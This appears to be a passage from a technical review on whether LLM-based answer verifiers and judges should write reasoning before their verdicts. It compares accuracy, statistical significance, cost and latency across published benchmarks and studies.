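| CompassVerifier-3B | 76.9% | 74.5% | 86.6% | 79.3% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 76.3% | 76.4% | 87.5% | 80.3% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 78.0% | 81.0% | 88.3% | 84.7% |
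| SCI-Verifier-4B | 85.4% | 84.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 86.3% | 85.5% | 90.3% | 89.7% |

On the hard part of VerifyBench, the six models other than the two SCI-Verifiers all lose 3.6 to 13.3 points with the other prompt. On SCI-VerifyBench, four of these six gain, including gpt-oss-20b, which gains 7.8 points. Neither prompt is consistently better, so a comparison that uses only one may not hold with another. The two models that gain the most, gpt-oss-20b and CompassVerifier-32B, were both used to filter SCI-VerifyBench. The new prompt may have helped them partly by changing the verdicts that the filter had selected against.

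The prompts may also have changed how much the models reasoned. The researchers' own prompt requires a step-by-step analysis. The other prompt allows reasoning but, as printed, instructs the verifier to respond with "[Correct]" or "[Incorrect]" and doesn't request any analysis. A general-purpose model might reason less under the second prompt, while SCI-Verifier would probably keep reasoning because of its training. Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording could therefore be an effect of reasoning.

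### Asking for a bare verdict and forcing one

A model told to give only its answer may write out its reasoning anyway. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much this distorts estimates of what reasoning adds. They found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing prevented the model from reasoning in the direct-answer condition.

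They compared two kinds of direct answer. For a *requested* answer, they told the model to give only its final answer. For a *forced* answer, they also started the reply with the opening of the final-answer box and let the model add at most 16 tokens. They tested 29 open-weight models on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and a set of logic and language tasks.

On both mathematics benchmarks, an average of 43% of the requested answers were longer than 16 tokens. About two thirds of these long answers contained at least one real step of reasoning, compared with at most 1% of the short ones. The reasoning also affected accuracy. Models were right on 38.0% of the MATH-500 questions they answered at length, compared with 17.7% when forced to answer the same questions directly and 46.9% when told to reason step by step.

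The effect was large even for the most accurate model they tested, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode switched off. On MATH-500, step-by-step reasoning appeared to add 2.7 points when compared with requested answers, but 16.0 points when compared with forced ones. If *w* is the share of requested answers that are long, a rough rule connects the two:

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − *w*) × gain over forced answers

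For Qwen4-Max, *w* was 79%, so the rule gives 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points. By the same rule, if a verifier reasoned without being asked on 40% of responses, a true gain of 5 points would be measured as 3. The rule assumes that long answers are as accurate as reasoned ones and that short answers are as accurate as forced ones. It failed on HotpotQA because the answers there are often long names, so a long answer didn't necessarily contain reasoning.

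Ariel and colleagues studied models that answer questions rather than judge answers. Verifiers may reason unprompted less often, since comparing a response with a reference usually leaves less to work out. Still, the finding matters for both of the closest comparisons. In Chen and colleagues' test, the run that asked for reasoning cost about 50% more than the verdict-only run, so its outputs were evidently longer, but the verdict-only run could still have included some reasoning. In *SCI-Verifier*, the verdict-only prompt still contained an instruction to check algebra step by step, which some models may have followed in writing. In both cases, any reasoning in the verdict-only run would make the measured benefit of reasoning too small. xVerify and CompassVerifier avoid this problem on VerifierBench because their one-token outputs leave no room for written reasoning.

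Forcing an answer by starting a model's reply can change its accuracy even if the model wasn't going to reason. In the study, Qwen3.6-35B rarely showed its working when asked for only the answer, but its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the researchers started the reply for it. A test of verifiers should therefore report verdicts without reasoning obtained both by asking for them and by starting the reply. If the two sets of results agree, the format of the baseline probably isn't affecting the result.

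### How much could be chance

Chen and colleagues' GPT-4o test avoids most of the problems above, but the differences they found are small enough for chance to matter. On the 6,122 responses in the test set, GPT-4o made 221 errors without reasoning and 187 with it, a gain of 0.56 points. If each figure came from a separate sample of responses, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.9639 × 0.0361 / 6,122 + 0.9695 × 0.0305 / 6,122) ≈ 0.0032

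The standard error is 0.32 points, so the gain is about 1.7 standard errors, a little short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require for statistical significance. On the generalization set, the loss of 0.26 points is 0.8 standard errors.

This calculation isn't quite the right one, because GPT-4o judged the same responses under both prompts. Many responses are easy under either prompt, and others are hard under both or have a faulty label. They contribute to the standard error above but reveal nothing about which prompt is better. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, leaves them out. It uses only two counts: *b*, the number of responses that GPT-4o judged correctly only without reasoning, and *c*, the number it judged correctly only with reasoning. If reasoning made no difference, each of these responses would be equally likely to fall into either group,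 like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is:

*z* = (*c* − *b*) / √(*b* + *c*)

The published accuracies show that *c* − *b* is 34, but they don't give the individual values of *b* and *c*, which depend on how many responses GPT-4o misjudged under both prompts.

| Errors made under both prompts | *b* | *c* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 187 | 221 | 1.7 |
| 54 | 133 | 167 | 2.0 |
| 120 | 67 | 101 | 2.6 |
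| 187 | 0 | 34 | 5.8 |

The small gain on the test set passes the usual threshold for statistical significance if at least 54 of the 187 errors made with reasoning also occurred without it. That much overlap seems likely, since the model and the rules were the same and any wrong label counts against both prompts, so the gain may be real. On the generalization set, GPT-4o made 247 errors without reasoning and 264 with it. This apparent loss would pass the threshold only if at least 218 errors were common to both, so it could easily be due to chance.

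Even McNemar's test would make the results look somewhat more certain than they are, because it treats the responses as independent although several models answered the same questions and 928 responses in the test set were created by artificially varying the data. Resampling whole questions instead of single responses can account for this. Either method requires the label and both verdicts for every response, which accuracy tables don't contain. Repeating each run would also show how much GPT-4o's verdicts vary under an unchanged prompt.

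Some of the evidence against reasoning is just as uncertain. The largest loss Feng and colleagues found when CompassVerifier reasoned was 2.6 points on 1,000 responses, about 1.6 standard errors if the comparison is treated as unpaired. Chance can't plausibly explain ByteDance's result of 79 errors against 3, since *z* is at least 8 however much the two sets of errors overlap, but a significance test can't correct for the way ByteDance chose the cases.

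### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use the same model weights and marking rules in both conditions and change only whether the prompt asks for reasoning before the verdict. For trained verifiers, researchers would train two copies of one model on the same responses and labels, one to reason first and the other to give only a verdict. They would test both conditions with several prompt wordings, since the choice of prompt can shift a score by more than ten points. Ariel and colleagues used 24 randomly drawn prompt templates for each condition.

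In the bare condition, the researchers would write everything up to the verdict, then allow only the tokens for "correct" and "incorrect". This prevents written reasoning and guarantees a readable verdict. In one of their checks, Ariel and colleagues similarly restricted forced answers to the options in the question.

The reasoning condition will produce some outputs without a verdict, and the comparison has to count them. Suppose a reasoning verifier runs out of space on 50 of 1,000 responses and judges 912 of the other 950 correctly, while a bare-verdict verifier judges 940 of the 1,000 correctly. The reasoning verifier's accuracy is 96% if the researchers drop the unfinished outputs but 91.2% if they count them as errors, compared with 94% for the bare-verdict verifier. Unfinished outputs can be common. When Ariel and colleagues switched on the thinking modes of eight models, a limit of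 30,720 tokens still cut off 11.4% of the outputs on GSM8K, and 42.2% for one model. Formatting can also distort the bare-verdict results. One large Qwen model left out the required box in 81% of its requested answers on GSM8K, so a strict scoring program would have marked even the right ones as wrong.

The test cases should come in two sets, with results reported separately. One set would be a random sample of the responses the verifier will judge in use. The other would contain hard cases chosen without favouring either format, for example by answer type, or by disagreement within a group of other verifiers, half of which reason. A developer who knows how common hard cases are in their own data could then combine the two gains with the formula for *h*. Separate results would also show whether reasoning lowers accuracy on ordinary answers. If it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points there and raised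 it by 16.6 on hard cases, it would raise overall accuracy only where hard cases made up more than about 1.8% of the total.

The two sets need very different sizes. If *d* is the share of responses on which exactly one of the two verdicts is right, and *g* is the true gain, the number of responses needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gain is roughly:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × *d* / *g*²

The test needs fewer than 500 responses for hard cases with *d* at 15% and a gain of 5 points. For ordinary answers with *d* at 3% and a gain of half a point, it needs about 9,400, more than either of Chen and colleagues' sets contains.

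## Grading without a reference answer

Much of the published support for verifiers that reason comes from reference-free grading, where the verifier sees only the question and the response. It can solve the problem itself and compare answers, or check the response's solution line by line. Writing out steps helps language models most on tasks like these.

Grading with a reference answer and grading without one don't necessarily call for reasoning on the same responses. In the earlier question of how many subsets a set of 19 elements has, a verifier with the reference answer 524288 can reject the response 262144 at a glance, while a verifier without the reference has to calculate. If the response is 2^19, the verifier without the reference can accept it directly from the rule that a set of *n* elements has 2^*n* subsets, but the verifier with the reference has to recall or calculate 2^19 to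 compare it with 524288.

A simple model shows why a gain on one task may not appear on the other. Suppose a verifier solves every question itself, compares answers without error, and judges one right and one wrong response to each question. Let *s* be the probability that its own answer is right, and *m* the probability that its own answer, when wrong, happens to match the wrong response. Then:

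accuracy = ½ × *s* + ½ × (1 − (1 − *s*) × *m*)

When *m* is 0.2, reasoning that raises *s* from 0.6 to 0.8 raises verdict accuracy from 76% to 88%. A correct reference answer in effect sets *s* to 1, so better problem-solving adds nothing. Reasoning could then help only with comparing the response to the reference, which is assumed to be perfect in this model.

### Removing the reference

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), whose hard part appears in several of the comparisons above, also tests how well the same models judge the same responses without the references. The main set has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong response, so guessing would score 50%. At least two people labelled every response. The table shows eight of the twelve models.

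| Verifier | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 44.5% |

Qwen3-32B made five times as many errors without the reference answers as with them. Qwen3-1.7B with the reference answers was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-235B without them, although the larger model has 138 times as many parameters. Only the smallest model, which did worse than guessing with or without the reference answers, did not benefit from them.

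This experiment shows how much room for improvement each task leaves, though it doesn't compare verdicts given with and without reasoning. On these responses, changing how Qwen3-32B judges could add at most 4.2 points with the reference and 21.1 points without it. Reasoning could therefore help a lot in reference-free grading even if it helps very little when the verifier has the reference.

### Generative verifiers

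Before 2024, developers usually trained verifiers for mathematics as classifiers, which output a number and no text. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained language models to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" instead. They tested a version that answers immediately and one that first checks the solution step by step. With *x* again standing for the whole prompt and *z* for written reasoning, the possible scores are:

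- direct score: *p*(Yes | *x*)
- reasoned score: *p*(Yes | *x*, *z*), with *z* drawn from *p*(*z* | *x*)
- averaged score: (1/*K*) × Σ *p*(Yes | *x*, *z*ᵢ), over *K* separately drawn pieces of reasoning

The direct score is the same kind of quantity as Su and colleagues' soft reward, except that the prompt contains no reference answer. The averaged score reduces the effect of mistakes in any single piece of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues normally averaged over 32 pieces for each solution.

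One of their examples shows an error that reasoning can catch. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month. He also gets Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. An incorrect solution treats $10 as the price of the pair, discounts it to $8 and concludes that he saves $42. A classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning verifier calculated that the pair costs $16, and its averaged score was 0.0015. Given the reference answer, $34, a verifier would only have had to compare it with the solution's $42.

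Zhang and colleagues used the scores to choose among many solutions to the same problem. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, a nine-billion-parameter reasoning verifier raised the share that Gemini 1.0 Pro solved from 73% to 93.4%. This gain doesn't measure the value of reasoning, because any competent verifier helps when there are many solutions to choose from. Their results on mathematics questions from MMLU better separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of choosing among solutions.

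| Subject | Single solution | Chosen by a classifier | Chosen by a reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The classifier is a rough stand-in for a verdict without reasoning, since the direct "Yes" score did about as well as the classifier or slightly better in the researchers' other tests. Most of the improvement came from using a verifier at all. Reasoning added between 0.5 and 3.5 points, with larger gains on harder subjects, even though both verifiers had trained only on school mathematics.

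Gemini 1.0 Pro was given a correct solution when it wrote the example checks used for training on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues found that this significantly improved the resulting verifier, which itself worked without a reference.

Averaging over 32 pieces of reasoning is expensive. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared it with self-consistency, a method that samples many solutions and takes the most common final answer, with no verifier. If a model writes *S* solutions and checks each one *V* times, and a check is *λ* times as long as a solution, the total cost in units of one solution is:

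*C* = *S* × (1 + *λ* × *V*)

Singhi and colleagues allowed their fine-tuned verifier twice as many tokens for a check as for a solution, so generating a solution and checking it 32 times takes 65 times as much computing power as generating it alone. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the verifier needed 8 times as much computing power as self-consistency to match it, even though it used only a quarter as many solutions. It needed 128 times as much to beat self-consistency's best result by 3.8%. The checks were more useful on the hardest problems, where the relative improvement over self-consistency reached 30%.

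These figures are evidence against using a lot of compute on reference-free checks, but they aren't evidence for giving a verdict without reasoning first, because self-consistency uses no verdicts. Voting also can't replace a verifier when the task is to grade one particular response.

### Choosing the better of two responses

Another large body of evidence comes from preference tasks, in which the judge reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. The choice may depend on tone, safety or helpfulness as well as correctness. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a standard set of such pairs, with thinking mode on and off. They presented every pair in both orders. In one of the conditions without thinking, they also gave the judge a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.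 The table shows the results for the 4B model.

| Category | No thinking | No thinking, with reference | Thinking, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 70.3% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 90.0% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 85.7% | 96.1% |
| Average | 79.1% | 85.3% | 89.7% |

Thinking added more than ten points on average. The thinking judge also did better on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of the benchmark, averaging 84.45 compared with 75.57 for the non-thinking judge.

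But the reference alone, without any thinking, produced more than half of the average gain, even though another model wrote it and it could have been wrong. For reference-based grading, the most useful comparison would be between thinking and non-thinking judges that both have the reference. Of these two, the main results include only the non-thinking judge, so they don't show how much thinking would add.

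On safety, a written rubric describing what counts as a proper refusal helped the 4B judge more than thinking did. The judge reached 95.3% with the rubric and no thinking, compared with 87.7% by thinking. As with the marking conventions that Zhao, Shi and Shi describe, stating the standard helped more than leaving the model to infer it.

In a separate test of bias, thinking made the 4B judge less sensitive to the order of the two responses it compared. It kept the same preference after they swapped places in 83.4% of cases without thinking and 91.3% with it. This benefit doesn't apply to a verifier that compares a single response with a reference, which can't favour whichever response comes first.

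Skill at judging preferences may not carry over to judging correctness either. Yan and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a model that scores responses without a reference. It picks the preferred response in 93.3% of RewardBench's pairs, but it scored the right response above the wrong one for only 63.5% of VerifyBench's questions.

### Tracking events in a video

Weng and Huang (2026) come closest to showing which part of the task needs written reasoning. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, they compared direct verdicts, read from the probabilities of the two answer letters, with verdicts that followed a written rationale.

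One of their tasks is a shell game, in which an object is hidden under one of three cups and the cups change places. The verifier reads two accounts of where the object was at each stage and chooses the one that matches the video. The researchers made 60 pairs of videos for this and a similar task with switches. Both videos in a pair begin and end the same way and come with the same two accounts, but a different account is correct for each video. The verifier succeeds on a pair only if it chooses correctly for both videos, which independent guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

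| Verifier | Direct verdict | Reasoned verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9.2% | 100.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 9.2% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| Molmo2-8B | 1.7% | 25.0% |

When giving direct verdicts, the models usually chose the same account for both videos, so they scored below chance. Weng and Huang then replaced the video with text to find out where the direct verdicts went wrong. Direct verdicts still succeeded only 10% to 12.5% of the time when the text listed the events, such as which cups had changed places, but all four models reached 100% when it gave the resulting states, such as where the object was after each move.

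The models could therefore compare two sequences in a single pass but couldn't combine a series of moves, a task much like the rotation task that He and colleagues' models failed without written reasoning. The correct sequence of states is in effect a reference answer, and none of the models needed to reason when they were shown it.

The rationale helped only when it was long enough. Weng and Huang cut off the models' reasoning at various points and read the verdict at each one. Three models stayed below 20% through the first 64 tokens but reached 62% to 84% by 256 tokens.

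Reasoning was much less useful on 400 natural videos, where the verifier first had to find the event in question. It brought no significant gain for any of the four models under the main protocol. When the wrong statement denied that the event happened, reasoning lowered accuracy by 23.5 points for Qwen3-VL-32B and 22.9 points for InternVL3.5-38B. In a related analysis of Qwen's reasoned answers, 396 of the 440 wrong ones concluded that the event never occurred. Written reasoning can combine information that a model has, but if the model has missed something in the video, reasoning may only make the mistake look better supported. The same is probably true of a text verifier judging a factual answer without knowing the fact.

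### Reading the answerer's reasoning

All of this evidence concerns reasoning that the verifier writes itself, but a verifier may also read the reasoning of the model that answered the question. That reasoning is part of the prompt *x* and is usually an argument for the answer being judged.

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) measured how seeing the reasoning behind an answer affects a judge's verdict. Qwen3-8B answered 500 short factual questions from Natural Questions, and several LLM judges marked its answers without a reference. The judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning, and always gave a verdict without reasoning first. To get the correct marks, the researchers had another model compare the answers with the dataset's references.

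| Judge | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, answer and reasoning | Answers accepted, answer only | Answers accepted, answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% | 33.2% | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 74.0% | 44.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% | 76.2% | 55.8% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 84.0% | 43.0% | 18.8% |

Only 23.2% of the answers were right. When Qwen3-8B could see the reasoning, it accepted about 86% of the wrong ones, up from about 50%. The reasoning did not mislead the stronger judges in this way, and two of them became more accurate, perhaps because it showed how uncertain the answer was. But a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 76.8%, and only Claude's 84.0% in the table beats that.

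The same caution applies to an apparent success on GSM8K, where the answerer's reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%. But 94.0% of the answers were right, and the judge accepted 99.0% of them, so it had almost stopped rejecting answers.

Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers with the original reasoning, 18.4% when four such statements came at the beginning, and 39.2% when they came at the end. The statements did not affect whether the answers were right, so GPT-4o's judgments must have depended partly on how coherent the reasoning looked.

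These results are not evidence against letting a verifier reason, because none of the judges wrote reasoning of their own. They do support giving weaker verifiers only the final answer as a precaution, or only the last step, as Su and colleagues did. A reference answer should make a verifier harder to persuade, but Tu and colleagues didn't test this.

### What reasoning does to a judge's scores

There is also evidence that reasoning can make a judge worse, by removing information from its scores. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models score responses from 1 to 9. They read each score in two ways. The mode is the single most probable score, and the mean weights every score by its probability:

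mean = Σ *k* × *p*(*k*), for *k* from 1 to 9

Suppose a judge gives one response a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and another response a 7 with probability 0.9 and an 8 with probability 0.1. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the mean scores are 7.4 and 7.1, which shows a slight preference for the first response. If the judge writes that each response deserves a 7 before scoring it, nearly all of the probability moves to 7 and the preference disappears.

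Wang and colleagues found this narrowing in practice. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses one at a time, the standard deviation of its scores (rescaled to 0–1) was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. The effect on accuracy depended on how the researchers read the scores.

| Judge on RewardBench | Mode, no reasoning | Mode, reasoning | Mean, no reasoning | Mean, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
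| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 85.1% | 88.0% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 69.6% | 79.3% | 72.7% |

Across all four models and two benchmarks, judges that scored without reasoning did better in 30 of 40 cases when the researchers used the mean. But when the judges named the better response instead of scoring both, reasoning generally helped, except for GPT-4o on RewardBench.

Judging an answer "correct" or "incorrect" is closer to naming a winner than to giving a score out of nine. If a benchmark only counts verdicts, a narrower spread does no harm as long as the verdict is right. Losing spread matters more when a developer uses the probability as a graded reward, though averaging over several pieces of reasoning, as Zhang and colleagues did, can recover some of it.

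More recent work suggests that scores can remain informative after reasoning. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had a verifier compare pairs of attempts by AI agents at computer tasks, one successful and one not. They prompted it to analyse both attempts and then score each on a 20-level scale, and they used the mean score, weighted by the probability of each level. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier, ordinary whole-number scores tied in 26.7% of comparisons, while the mean scores never tied.

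Breaking a tie can put the wrong response ahead. Kwok and colleagues ran 100 judgements of one pair of attempts to speed up a database query. On a five-level scale, the successful attempt had the higher most probable score 12 times, and the two attempts tied 88 times. When mean scores were compared instead, the successful attempt came out ahead 69 times and the failed attempt 31 times. With means on a 20-level scale, those counts were 77 and 23. If a tie counts as half a success, the three methods score 56, 69 and 77 out of 100.

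Combining reasoning with graded scores can also work better than using either alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 doesn't give developers its token probabilities, so Kwok and colleagues passed its written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and read the probabilities of Gemini's scores. With one evaluation per pair, this combination identified the successful attempt 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores and 74.7% for Gemini alone.

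The probability of a single word can also stop varying. Kwok and colleagues compared their method with TOPReward, which judges a robot's progress in a video by the probability that a model gives to the word "True". That probability tended to reach 1.0 almost immediately, so it couldn't distinguish the later stages of an attempt that eventually failed. Judging progress in a video is very different from matching two answers, but a developer who wants a graded reward from a bare verdict should check that its probabilities vary.

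## What reasoning costs, and how to spend it only where needed

Companies that host language models charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. If a prompt has *I* tokens at a price of *α* each, and the output has *O* tokens at a price of *β* each, then:

cost of one verdict = *α* × *I* + *β* × *O*

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) give this formula in *SLMJury*, a comparison of 16 small models as judges. An output token usually costs four to eight times as much as an input token, but a verifier reads far more than it has to write. In SCI-VerifyBench, the average response is 2,980 tokens long and the average reference answer is 25. A verdict without reasoning adds only a few output tokens, so nearly all of its cost is for input, which the developer pays for whether or not the verifier reasons.

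The table applies the formula to prices that Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) recorded on 20 and 21 September for *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a study of cheap and expensive judges. It assumes 3,500 input tokens, enough for an average response plus the question, the reference and some instructions, and 10 output tokens for a verdict without reasoning. Some of these models may not let users switch reasoning off completely.

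| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | 1,000 bare verdicts | 1,000 verdicts with 300 output tokens | 1,000 verdicts with 5,000 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.40 / $1.60 | $1.42 | $1.88 | $9.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 / $3 | $1.78 | $2.65 | $16.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 | $7.10 | $10.00 | $57.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $14.20 | $20.00 | $114.00 |
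| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $35.50 | $50.00 | $285.00 |

A paragraph or two of reasoning raises the cost of a verdict by a third to a half, while 5,000 tokens of reasoning make it roughly seven to nine times as expensive. The relative increase is larger when the input is shorter. If the developer passes only the final step of the response and the input shrinks to 500 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol costs $2.20 per 1,000 verdicts without reasoning and $8.00 per 1,000 with 300 output tokens each. Both are cheaper than with the longer input, but reasoning now multiplies the cost by 3.6.

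### The price of an extra correct verdict

In Chen and colleagues' test, using GPT-4o to judge the 6,122 responses cost $13.09 without reasoning and $20.15 with it, or 0.21 and 0.33 cents per response. The cost rose by only 54% because GPT-4o had to process the same long responses either way.

The additional $7.06 bought about 34 more correct verdicts, at roughly 21 cents each. In general:

price of an extra correct verdict = extra cost per response / gain in accuracy

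Chen and colleagues also report GPT-4o's costs for judging 200 responses of each question type. Reasoning raised the cost by 78% for classification but by only 52% for mathematics, where verdicts without reasoning were already the most expensive, presumably because the responses were longest. At these rates, each extra correct verdict on the test set would cost about 5 cents in classification and about $2 in mathematics, where reasoning corrected almost nothing. On the generalization set, at the same rates, reasoning would have cost about $8 more and produced 17 fewer correct verdicts.

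The economic argument for reasoning only about some responses is that each extra correct verdict costs much less when the cases are hard. If reasoning added 0.115 cents per response, as it did on the test set, and raised accuracy by 16.6 points, the gap between ByteDance's two verifiers on unstable cases, each extra correct verdict would cost 0.7 cents, a thirtieth of the 21 cents above.

### Waiting time and self-hosted verifiers

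Output length affects speed more than it affects the bill, because a model processes its input in parallel but generates its output one token at a time. Output length also has a larger effect on cost when developers run the model on their own hardware, because they then pay for processor time.

Chen and colleagues timed several judges on identical GPUs. xVerify-7B, which gives only a verdict, took an average of 67 seconds to judge 200 responses. Auto-J-13B, which writes a critique before its rating, took 2,847 seconds, or about 14 seconds per response. JudgeLM-7B took 441 seconds, although its prompt requests the score first and an explanation afterwards. Most of that time probably went on the explanation, which could not affect the score, so a developer could save it by stopping the output after the first line. The models also differ in other ways, so the ratios between these times are only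 a rough guide to how much writing slows a judge down.

### Accuracy and output length

*SCI-Verifier* reports how many tokens each verifier wrote on VerifierBench. The table sorts some of them by average output.

| Verifier | Average output tokens | Accuracy | Trained specially for verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 1 | 78.03% | yes |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 1 | 89.88% | yes |
| GPT-5 | 203 | 91.80% | no |
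| SCI-Verifier-8B | 637 | 93.01% | yes |
| Qwen3-30B, chat version | 972 | 88.78% | no |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,858 | 85.55% | no |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 2,439 | 90.42% | no |
| Qwen3-235B | 5,044 | 88.36% | no |

Qwen3-235B wrote about 5,000 times as much as CompassVerifier-32B and was slightly less accurate. SCI-Verifier-8B and GPT-5 were more accurate than both with a few hundred tokens. GPT-5 hides its reasoning from users, however, so its token count may cover only the visible text. The verifiers also differ in size and training, so the table doesn't show how writing more would affect the accuracy of any one of them.

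A developer who hosts a verifier can sometimes spend less by running a small model that reasons instead of a large one that doesn't, because the arithmetic a model does is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by the tokens it reads and writes. With a 3,000-token input, SCI-Verifier-8B would process 3,637 tokens and CompassVerifier-32B 3,001, but SCI-Verifier-8B would do only about 30% of the arithmetic because it has a quarter of the parameters. It would still usually take longer to answer, because it writes 637 tokens in sequence.

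### How much reasoning is useful

The thinking version of Qwen3-30B wrote two and a half times as much as the chat version on VerifierBench and scored 1.6 points higher. It also wrote far more on the hard part of VerifyBench and on SCI-VerifyBench, but scored 0.1 and 1.2 points lower, respectively. The SCI-Verifier paper concludes that reasoning models have no clear advantage over chat models in this task. But the chat version could also reason, and its outputs averaged hundreds of tokens, so these results are evidence only against long reasoning.

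The paper's training experiments support the same conclusion, since fine-tuning on full-length reasoning did no better than fine-tuning on short summaries. The researchers attribute this to verification being fairly simple and needing only brief reasoning from a few fixed angles. That is plausible for a comparison like 2^19 and 524288, which takes one line of arithmetic to check.

Laddha and colleagues had 13 small models judge solutions to mathematics, science and general questions, with the reference answer provided and a limit of either 10 or 8,192 tokens. All four models with at least eight billion parameters did better with the 10-token limit, by 1.5 to 3.1 points. Seven of the nine smaller models did better with the higher limit, by as much as 22 points for a 1B model.

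The effect of reasoning also depended on the subject. In mathematics, where the reference was often a complete worked solution, short verdicts were more accurate for eight of the 13 models. On general questions, reasoning was more accurate for eight of the 13. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a set of questions about which of two things a pronoun refers to. Comparing two choices shouldn't require so much thought, so perhaps the model was working out its own answer instead of relying on the reference. Unlike the reasoning prompt, the short prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer, so not all of these differences are due to reasoning.

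Many newer models have an adjustable effort setting, but the benefit of raising it varies. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning from about 2,400 tokens per proof to 10,400. Its agreement with the correct marks stayed at 84.0%, while the cost of grading 200 proofs rose from $7.07 to $28.61. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest. Gemini did not improve with more reasoning even though grading a proof is much harder than comparing two final answers.

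An effort setting doesn't guarantee a particular amount of reasoning either. In a study of automated scoring described below, Gemini 3 Flash used an average of 716 reasoning tokens at medium effort and 417 at high effort, so it cost more at medium.

### Repeating a bare verdict

A developer could also spend the money on several verdicts and take the majority. Suppose a verifier judges a given response correctly with probability *p* each time. A majority of three independent verdicts is then correct with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which changes the accuracy on that response by:

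gain = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (2*p* − 1)

Voting therefore helps on responses that the verifier usually judges correctly and hurts on those that it usually misjudges. The gain is less than *p*(1 − *p*), which is half the probability that two runs disagree. If two runs disagree on 4% of responses, three votes can raise accuracy by less than two percentage points. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) uses two verdicts on each item in a labelled sample to derive the tightest possible bounds on accuracy for any number of votes. A developer can use these bounds to check whether voting is worthwhile before paying for it.

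*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) compared voting with reasoning. The models marked 900 conversations in which high-school students explained their answers to mathematics questions. Each call judged one criterion of a marking scheme, and the mark given by the majority of three human raters counted as correct. The table gives Cohen's κ and the cost per 1,000 judgments at March 2026 prices, assuming three votes cost three times as much as one.

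| Model | One call, least reasoning | Three votes, least reasoning | One call, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.750 ($0.27) | 0.757 ($0.81) | 0.742 ($0.51) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.756 ($0.95) | 0.772 ($2.85) | 0.763 ($1.85) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 ($3.22) | 0.714 ($9.66) | 0.763 ($6.12) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.713 ($0.67) | 0.717 ($2.01) | 0.771 ($1.91) |

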